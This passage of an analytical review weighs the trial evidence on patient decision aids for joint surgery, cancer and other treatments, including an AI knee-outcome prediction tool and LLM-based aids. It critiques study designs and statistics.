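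Later tests have not confirmed the result. In *The Impact Of Decision Aids On Adults Considering Hip Or Knee Surgery*, Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2020) studied ten US health systems that used aids from Health Dialog, which had co-produced Group Health's videos. Between 2012 and 2015, 53.9% of hip patients who used an aid had a replacement within six months, compared with 29.1% of those who did not use one. For knee patients, the figures were 32.4% and 24.4%. After matching and adjustment, the odds of surgery were 2.59 times as high for hip patients who used an aid and 1.77 times as high for knee patients who did.

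This study wasn't randomized either, and it probably doesn't show that the aids push people toward surgery. Some clinics may have offered the aid only to people who were already good candidates for surgery, and the researchers counted patients as users only if they had also completed surveys before and after using it. Many patients used the aid as part of a visit to an orthopedic practice that earned a fee for each operation. Nearly identical material was associated with a sharp fall in surgery in one setting and a higher rate in the other, so it is hard to attribute either result to the material.

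Hurley and colleagues cite a randomized trial of hip and knee patients that found no significant difference in how many chose surgery. The trial protocol *Evaluation of a shared decision-making strategy with online decision aids* cites another, of 343 patients, in which an aid was cost-effective and health outcomes were similar. These aids probably have a small effect on joint replacement, if any, when nothing else about the clinic changes.

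### Is fewer operations a success?

Health systems often want decision aids to reduce surgery because that saves money, but Hurley and colleagues point out that this isn't the aids' purpose. Suppose 70 of 100 candidates have an operation under usual care, but only 55 would want it if well informed. An aid that lowers the number to 55 corrects a bias toward surgery, while one that lowers it to 40 introduces a bias against it, yet both would be reported as reducing surgery.

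To estimate how many patients would want the operation, researchers must first inform them, which is what the decision aid is for. If the aid favors one option, the estimate will be biased toward that option.

There are benign reasons to expect decision aids to lower surgery rates. Many patients overestimate what surgery will do for them. Group Health's chief of orthopedics recalled a man who expected a new joint to make him his club's tennis champion again. The videos covered the three-month recovery, the risk of infection and the 10 to 20 years that an artificial joint lasts. Trials also tend to recruit people who are already considering surgery, so more participants could decide against it than could newly decide in favor. An aid given to everyone with a painful knee would also reach people who have ruled out an operation because of a mistaken fear, and it might raise the number who want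 one. *Current Status and Future Prospects for Shared Decision Making*, a review of research on knee replacement, includes a study that tested an aid as a way to improve Black patients' access to surgery.

The increases in diabetes drugs and preventive mastectomy are evidence against a general bias in decision aids against treatment. Individual aids could still be biased, since one might favor a drug and another might discourage an operation. Looking at which patients stopped choosing surgery would be more informative. If the fall comes mostly from patients who care least about what surgery offers, as in the PSA trial, the aid is probably helping people follow their own priorities. If it is just as large among patients who badly want relief and don't much mind the risks, the aid is probably biased against surgery.

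### When an aid adds little

Several recent trials have found no benefit. Jansen, Henskens and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*, randomized 134 women at a Dutch hospital to standard care alone or with an online aid. The aid took 15 to 20 minutes, compared the types and timing of reconstruction, and included questions about the woman's values. All 66 women in the aid group completed it before first meeting the plastic surgeon.

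Decisional conflict after the decision was 17 out of 100 with the aid and 20 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. A year after surgery, both groups scored 16 on regret. More women without the aid had no reconstruction (15 of 59, against 9 of 61), but that difference is about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 either way. The trial was too small to show whether the aid changed what women chose.

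Standard care was very good. Women got leaflets and an explanation from the cancer surgeon or a nurse before they saw the plastic surgeon, who then spent about 43 minutes with them and showed them photographs and drawings. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that women without the aid would score 34 on decisional conflict, but these women scored 20, which is in the range where people tend to go ahead with a decision, so there was little left to improve. One of the plastic surgeons had also helped write the aid, which may have improved the information that every woman received. Jansen and colleagues did not test knowledge separately, so the aid may have taught women something that the trial missed.

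A trial in Xi'an, China, shows the opposite case. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid*, studied 98 people whose scans showed a small spot on the lung that was probably harmless but might be cancer. They could have repeat scans, a biopsy or surgery. In routine care, a doctor spent about ten minutes on the options. Half the patients also spent about 20 minutes with a nurse, who went through a paper decision aid and asked what mattered to them. Their decisional conflict scores averaged 22.9, compared with 48.0 in the control group.

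Patients who used an aid had similar scores in the two trials (17 and 23), but the scores of patients who did not use one differed widely (20 and 48). This comparison is rough, since the diseases, countries and versions of the scale differed, and in Xi'an the nurse's time may have mattered more than the printed aid. But it fits the idea that an aid mostly supplies what a consultation leaves out. The review's pooled averages therefore mix settings where usual care is thorough with settings where it is almost nothing, and a hospital can't use them to estimate its own likely benefit.

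The comparison group also matters in a German study of men with prostate cancer. In *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer*, Karschuck, Kessler and colleagues (2026) report that their earlier randomized trial of 1,115 men found no significant differences between an online aid and a printed brochure in treatment decisions or in seven other outcomes, including knowledge, decisional conflict and regret. They suspected they had measured too late, a month or more after the men used the aid, so they looked at 880 men who answered the same questions immediately before and after using it. Decisional conflict fell from 37.5 to 20.1, and distress, on a ten-point scale, from 6.2 to 3.1.

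Karschuck and colleagues conclude that the aid has strong effects that fade within four weeks. This is possible, but the second study had no comparison group and excluded 61% of users because their answers were incomplete. The brochure might have helped the men who read it just as much. That would also explain why the randomized trial found no difference, even if the aid's effects did not fade.

The men's knowledge improved on four of five questions and got worse on the fifth. Before using the aid, 59% correctly said that surgery is more likely than radiotherapy to cause urine leakage. Afterwards only 34% did, and most said the two were equally likely to cause it. The videos gave the rate of severe leakage as 9 in 100 men after surgery and 4 to 6 in 100 after radiotherapy. Karschuck and colleagues think the men may not have seen this difference as relevant, and plan to address it in the next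 update. The men may have decided that a gap of 3 to 5 in 100 was too small to matter, which is for them to judge, but their answers were scored as a drop in knowledge.

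## Do AI-based decision aids help patients?

AI can let a decision aid estimate results for the individual patient instead of giving averages, and answer questions in conversation. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) and *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) report randomized trials of individual predictions for people considering a knee replacement. Patients who used the tool reported better consultations, and in the second trial they also reported much better knee outcomes. But the knee improvement is hard to explain, and neither trial can show that the AI caused any of the benefits. The evidence on conversational aids is thinner.

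### How the knee tool works

The tool, Joint Insights, comes from the Boston company OM1. It is for people with advanced knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint wears down and becomes painful and stiff. These patients can have the knee replaced or continue with exercise, weight loss, painkillers and injections. They work through the tool's three modules before the consultation.

The education module explains the condition, compares surgical and non-surgical treatments, and includes a four-question test. In the preference module, the patient rates how much lasting pain relief she wants, how ready she is to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk she would accept, each on a scale with surgery at one end and non-surgical care at the other. Three more questions cover whether she knows enough, knows what matters most to her, and feels able to choose. Labeling the scales with treatments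 lets a patient who has already settled on surgery mark that end every time, so her answers would repeat her choice without testing it.

The prediction module uses a machine learning model trained on more than 700,000 people who had a knee replacement. From details such as the patient's age, weight, other illnesses, X-ray and current knee score, it estimates three things about surgery:

- the chance that her knee will improve noticeably
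- the chance that it will stay the same or get worse
- the chance of a serious complication, such as an infected joint, a blood clot in the lung or death

The patient and surgeon both get a report that shows these figures alongside a summary of her preferences.

The usual measure of such a model's accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gave a more favorable prediction to a randomly chosen patient who improved after surgery than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. This model scored 0.77 for benefit and 0.72 for complications.

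About 20 in 100 patients do not improve meaningfully after a knee replacement. If the model's scores for improvers and non-improvers follow two bell-shaped curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.77 means that the 20 patients with the worst predictions in a group of 100 would include about 9 who would not improve and 11 who would. Such predictions can inform a conversation about surgery, but they are not accurate enough to determine who should be offered an operation.

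The AUROC also measures only how well the model ranks patients, but patients need the predicted chances to be accurate. If the model halved every predicted chance, its AUROC would stay the same, but a woman with an 80% chance of improving would be told 40%. Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that no peer-reviewed paper describes how the model's developers built and tested it.

### Two trials at one clinic

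Both trials took place at a university clinic in Austin, Texas, that offers physical therapy, weight loss support and behavioral therapy as well as surgery. Researchers randomly assigned patients to the whole tool or the education module alone. The last knee scores in the table are from 4–6 months after the consultation or operation in the 2021 trial and 6–9 months after in the 2025 trial.

| | Tool (2021) | Education only (2021) | Tool (2025) | Education only (2025) |
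|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 69 | 60 | 101 | 100 |
| Decision quality (0–100) | 68.9 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Gave the top score for shared decision making | 88% | 53% | 68% | 59% |
| Had the treatment they wanted | 84% | 73% | 91% | 76% |
| Regret at 6–9 months (0–100) | | | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Knee score at the start (0–100) | 38.8 | 35.7 | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Knee score at 3 months | | | 51.4 | 48.3 |
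| Last knee score | 50.7 | 42.8 | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Had a knee replacement | 23% | 12% | 25% | 15% |

The 2021 paper reports that 76% of patients in one group and 64% in the other had the treatment they wanted. Those are percentages of everyone randomized, while the table uses only the patients analyzed. The difference between the groups in 2021 could be due to chance, but the one in 2025 (p = 0.004) probably was not. Neither trial on its own found a statistically significant difference in knee replacements.

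### What the better decision scores measure

The decision quality score rates the patient's conversation with the surgeon, based on five questions that patients answer afterward. The questions cover whether the surgeon offered a choice, discussed the reasons for and against surgery and other treatments, and asked what the patient wanted. In the 2025 trial, 62% of the tool group gave the highest possible answers, compared with 39% of the education group. The researchers left out the questionnaire's knowledge questions, partly because these focused on surgery, so neither trial shows whether the tool taught patients more than the education module alone.

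Some improvement in this score was almost guaranteed, because surgeons went through the personal report with every patient in the tool group, which required them to discuss the benefits and risks of surgery. Patients whose doctors would otherwise skip that discussion do benefit from it. But patients and surgeons knew who had the tool, and one of the two surgeons, Kevin Bozic, had helped develop it, as had Jayakumar. A surgeon who believes in a tool may hold better conversations when using it. Neither Bozic nor Jayakumar had a personal financial interest, though their university has a royalty agreement with OM1.

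Results were less consistent on a second questionnaire, in which patients rate how much effort the doctor made to explain their condition and take account of what matters to them. The tool group did far better in 2021, but the difference in 2025 was small and could have been due to chance. Decisional conflict was lower with the tool in 2025 (1.0 against 3.3), but both averages are close to zero.

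The 91% and 76% figures measure how many patients had the treatment they said they wanted, not whether it fit their values. A patient who wants surgery because of a false belief, and gets it, counts as a match. The figures probably also reflect how many patients had made up their minds. In the education group, 19 of 100 patients wanted surgery and 15 had it, yet 24 counted as mismatches. If every patient had had a clear preference, 10 of the 15 operations would have gone to patients who did not want surgery, which is hard to believe. More likely, many of the 24 were undecided. The tool may therefore have helped mainly by leaving fewer patients unsure. Consistent with this, Jayakumar and colleagues report that its users were more confident about their preference.

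### A knee improvement that surgery does not explain

The most striking result is from the 2025 trial, where the groups' knee scores were only 3 points apart three months after the consultation, but by 6–9 months the tool group was 22.5 points ahead (69.5 against 47.0, where 100 is perfect knee health). In the 2021 trial, the tool group gained only about 5 points more than the education group.

Extra operations can't account for this. Even if a knee replacement added 40 points more than other care, which is a generous assumption, ten extra operations per 100 patients would raise the group's average by only 4 points. Jayakumar and colleagues also found that patients in the tool group had similar knee scores whether or not they had surgery. The three quarters of the tool group who had no surgery must therefore have gained about 30 points, while the education group, most of whom also had no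 surgery, gained about 10. Both groups could use the same clinic services.

Missing data can't explain the gap either. Judging from the percentages in the paper, about 97 patients in the tool group and 96 in the education group had a knee score at 6–9 months. The researchers had also excluded 21 patients after randomization, in similar numbers from each group. Even if every missing patient in the tool group had the worst possible score, 0, and every missing patient in the education group had the best, 100, the tool group would still be ahead by about 6 points.

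The researchers suggest that the tool made patients more engaged, gave them more realistic expectations and helped them stick to their treatment. This is possible, and a record of how much physical therapy each patient did would help test it. But a single session with a decision aid would have to improve a knee about as much as replacement surgery does, and most trials of other aids found no clear effect on health. Patients knew which group they were in when they rated their own knees, in person or by telephone, and this may have inflated the difference between the groups. The clinic may also have given the two groups different care after the consultation. The result needs to be confirmed at another clinic, by staff who don't know which patients had the tool, before anyone relies on it.

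Regret was similar in both groups at 3 months and lower in the tool group at 6–9 months, when the two groups' knee scores also diverged. The lower regret may therefore result from the difference in knee scores rather than being separate evidence of better decisions.

### Does the tool lead to more surgery?

Both papers describe surgery rates in their two groups as similar, but in each trial the tool group had more operations, by nearly the same amount. Across both trials, 41 of 170 patients with the tool had a knee replacement (24%), compared with 22 of 160 without it (14%). The difference is about 10 percentage points, plus or minus about 8. This calculation was not part of either trial's plan, and in the 2021 trial more of the tool group had commercial insurance (36% against 15%), which may have made surgery easier to get. Even so, it is safer to assume that the tool probably increased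 surgery than that it made no difference.

One possible reason is that the model predicts results only for surgery, and showing patients predictions for only one option can steer them toward it. Jayakumar and colleagues want to add predictions for non-surgical care, which would require data on patients who chose it.

More surgery isn't necessarily a bad result. About half of the patients in the 2025 trial had Medicaid or were in a local program for people with low incomes, and some may have needed better information before accepting a useful operation. As with other aids, researchers would need to break down the operations by patients' priorities to tell whether the aid met that need or was biased toward surgery.

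### Which part of the tool helped?

Patients in the tool group got the preference questions, the predictions and a consultation built around the report, none of which the education group had. If the tool improved their decisions, any of these could be the reason. Asking patients what they want before the appointment needs no AI and might produce most of the gain. A trial could test this by adding a third group that gets the education and preference modules without the predictions.

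Two trials of a different aid that used individual outcome data give little evidence that predictions are what matters. As Jayakumar and colleagues describe them, the first found that the aid improved decisions at a busy knee surgery clinic, mostly because patients knew more. The second found no clear advantage over usual care in regret, satisfaction or quality of life.

The researchers also tried Joint Insights at a second clinic, in San Antonio, and interviewed staff and patients there. Before the clinic introduced the tool, patients noticed little discussion of rehabilitation and other non-surgical care. Afterwards, patients said their clinicians explained all the options thoroughly. But according to the project's final report, Bozic, Tsevat and colleagues' *Incorporating Patient-Reported Outcomes into Shared Decision Making with Patients with Osteoarthritis*, the clinic lacked the time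 and staff to keep using the tool. Clinicians also had a limited understanding of the algorithm and found its scores hard to discuss with patients.

Some clinicians there thought the scores could help them sort patients and make the clinic more efficient. A prediction meant to inform a patient's choice would then start to determine whether she was offered one. About half of the patients with the worst predictions in the earlier calculation would have improved.

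### A larger German trial without machine learning

A German trial tested a similar aid, the EKIT tool, on many more people. The patient picks her goals from a list of 31, and her surgeon estimates how likely a new knee is to achieve each one. The tool also shows how her knee compares with those of similar patients and whether she meets the national guideline's criteria for surgery, and it gives information about the operation. The trial's protocol, *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement* (Lange, Deckert and colleagues, 2021), describes no machine learning.

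*Value-based Total-Knee-Replacement* (Lützner, Sedlmayr and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which ten hospitals began with usual care and switched to the tool at randomly assigned times. Among the 1,055 patients analyzed, decision quality was good for 86.0% of those whose surgeon used the tool and 67.4% of the others. Good decision quality meant that a patient answered at least 60% of the knowledge questions correctly and preferred the treatment that the surgeon recommended.

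The gain in knowledge was clear, with 90.3% of the tool group passing that part against 75.2% of the comparison group. Agreement between patients' preferences and surgeons' recommendations was also higher, at 95.1% against 88.4%, but this is weaker evidence. The plan in the protocol was to compare preferences with the treatment patients received. Agreement with a recommendation is easier to reach because patients can defer to the surgeon. Before the consultation, 77.4% of the tool group already wanted a new knee, against 67.0% of the comparison group. Surgeons recommended one to most patients in both groups, so the tool group was more likely to agree from the start.

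A year later, average regret was almost the same with the tool (10.8) as without it (11.3), on the same scale that showed a 9-point difference in Texas. Among patients who had surgery, about 82% in each group said it met or exceeded their expectations. This trial was much larger than the Texas trial and ran at ten hospitals, so it is better evidence on whether a personalized knee aid reduces regret. It didn't test machine learning, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from using it.

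Better predictions might have helped, because the surgeons' estimates were wrong in consistent ways. The surgeons rated easier stair climbing and longer walks as very achievable, but fewer patients than expected felt they had reached these goals. They were too pessimistic about how well the knee would bend and how stable it would feel. A model trained on past patients' results could correct such errors. No group got predictions from a model, so the trial can't show whether correcting the errors would change anyone's choice.

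The German tool also gave more information about surgery than about the alternatives. Deckert, Slesaczeck and colleagues interviewed nine patients and eight surgeons for *Facilitators and barriers to the use of a personalised digital decision aid* (2025). One patient criticized the emphasis on surgery as unbalanced, and three had trouble understanding the diagrams. Doctors had rarely or never asked most of the patients about their treatment goals. Some felt overwhelmed when choosing goals and wanted more time, so sending the questions to patients at home might help.

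The public body that funded the trial decided in its *Beschluss des Innovationsausschusses beim Gemeinsamen Bundesausschuss* (2026) to pass the results to medical societies and registries for information. It noted that most of the hospitals were high-volume centers and that their patients overwhelmingly wanted surgery already. An aid might have more effect before a patient has seen a surgeon and made up her mind.

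### An LLM aid for juvenile arthritis

LLM-based aids are at an earlier stage. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) tested one for a disease that causes lasting joint inflammation in children and teenagers. Several drugs may be reasonable, treatment guidelines are often based on limited evidence, and patients frequently have to switch when a drug stops working. The aid asks about the patient's preferences, combines them with her medical record, searches a set of guidelines and drug information, and suggests up to two treatment plans. It runs on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

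Three specialists rated its output for ten real cases, to which the researchers had added invented preferences. They rated the output acceptable 97% of the time for safety and for acknowledging the patient's preferences, but only 70% of the time for the appropriateness of the treatment and 60% for factual consistency. A typical mistake was to recommend the drug methotrexate alone because the patient had done well on it before, when she had been taking it with another drug.

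The high score for acknowledging preferences is limited evidence that the aid used them, because the models in Basu's pilot also acknowledged patients' values but barely changed their recommendations. Barbaric and colleagues did not give the aid the same case with opposite preferences, so their ratings can't show whether preferences affected the plan.

The aid chose the same combination of drug classes as each specialist in only one case out of ten. The specialists agreed with one another just as rarely, and one pair never agreed, so the aid can't be scored against a correct answer. A confident recommendation from the aid is also risky, because a patient might not realize that three specialists could have suggested three other plans.

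The researchers also had GPT-5 score the aid. It gave an average of 2.3 out of 3 for treatment appropriateness, compared with the specialists' 1.8. A developer who relied on GPT-5's score alone would think more highly of the aid than the specialists did.

Thirty-four patients, 27 of them aged 12 to 18, watched a short demonstration of the aid and gave their views. Two thirds thought it would make choosing a medicine easier, but when asked whether it would help them choose one, just over half answered "maybe". Many liked the preference questions because these made them think about what they wanted before seeing the doctor, and some said the information would give them the confidence to speak up. This suggests that an LLM may be more useful for preparing patients to see their doctor than for picking their drugs. Nobody used the aid for a decision of their own, so the study offers no evidence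 about its effect on patients' choices or health.

### A capable model may not help its user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK, shows why an LLM should be tested with the people who will use it. Participants read medical scenarios and judged what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

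Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than people without an LLM. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without an LLM.

Information was lost in both directions. Many people didn't give the model the facts it needed. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and the person added more later in only 7 of those. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. People then left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models typically suggested about two conditions, mostly wrong ones, and people were little better than chance at picking out the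 right ones. One person trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A woman choosing between treatments could run into the same two problems. She might not mention that she hopes to have children, and an aid that didn't ask would leave out how each treatment affects fertility. Or the model might describe three good options fairly and completely, and she might still remember only the one it described most vividly.

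The trial is imperfect evidence on this question, though. It tested much older models than current ones, and newer models may ask better follow-up questions. The scenarios were invented, and doctors had agreed on the answer to each in advance, so the trial measured accuracy rather than whether people chose what suited them. Participants also had to describe someone else's illness, while a real patient knows her own symptoms and cares more about the result.

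When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the results were better than those from real people and only weakly related to them. Tests with simulated users, such as the study in which simulated caregivers pressed for worse treatments, can therefore reveal faults in a model but can't predict how well real patients will do with it. Scores on medical exam questions didn't predict this any better.

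### What reviews have been able to combine

*Leveraging artificial intelligence for collaborative care planning* (Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of research on AI in shared decision making. It included 39 of the 622 papers found in a March 2024 search, after duplicates and irrelevant papers were removed. The 2021 knee trial was among them, but most of the others were ethical arguments, opinion surveys, plans for future trials or descriptions of new tools. They share no measure of benefit that could be averaged, which is how a systematic review would normally estimate how well such tools work.

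This is a reason for caution about the review's summaries. For example, the review reports that a healthcare chatbot improves communication between doctors and patients, but it classes the source as a technical development study. Such a study can show that a chatbot works as designed without showing that it improves communication. The review is also too old to include the 2025 knee trial, the German results or the arthritis aid.

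Even the newer knee trials would be hard to combine. The Texas and German teams both reported "decision quality" from versions of the same questionnaire, but the Texas score is a rating of the conversation with the surgeon, while the German one requires knowledge and agreement with the surgeon's recommendation, so an average of the two would have no clear meaning. Both teams measured regret on the same scale, but the tool appeared to help in Texas and not in Germany, and an average would hide that difference, which is what most needs explaining.
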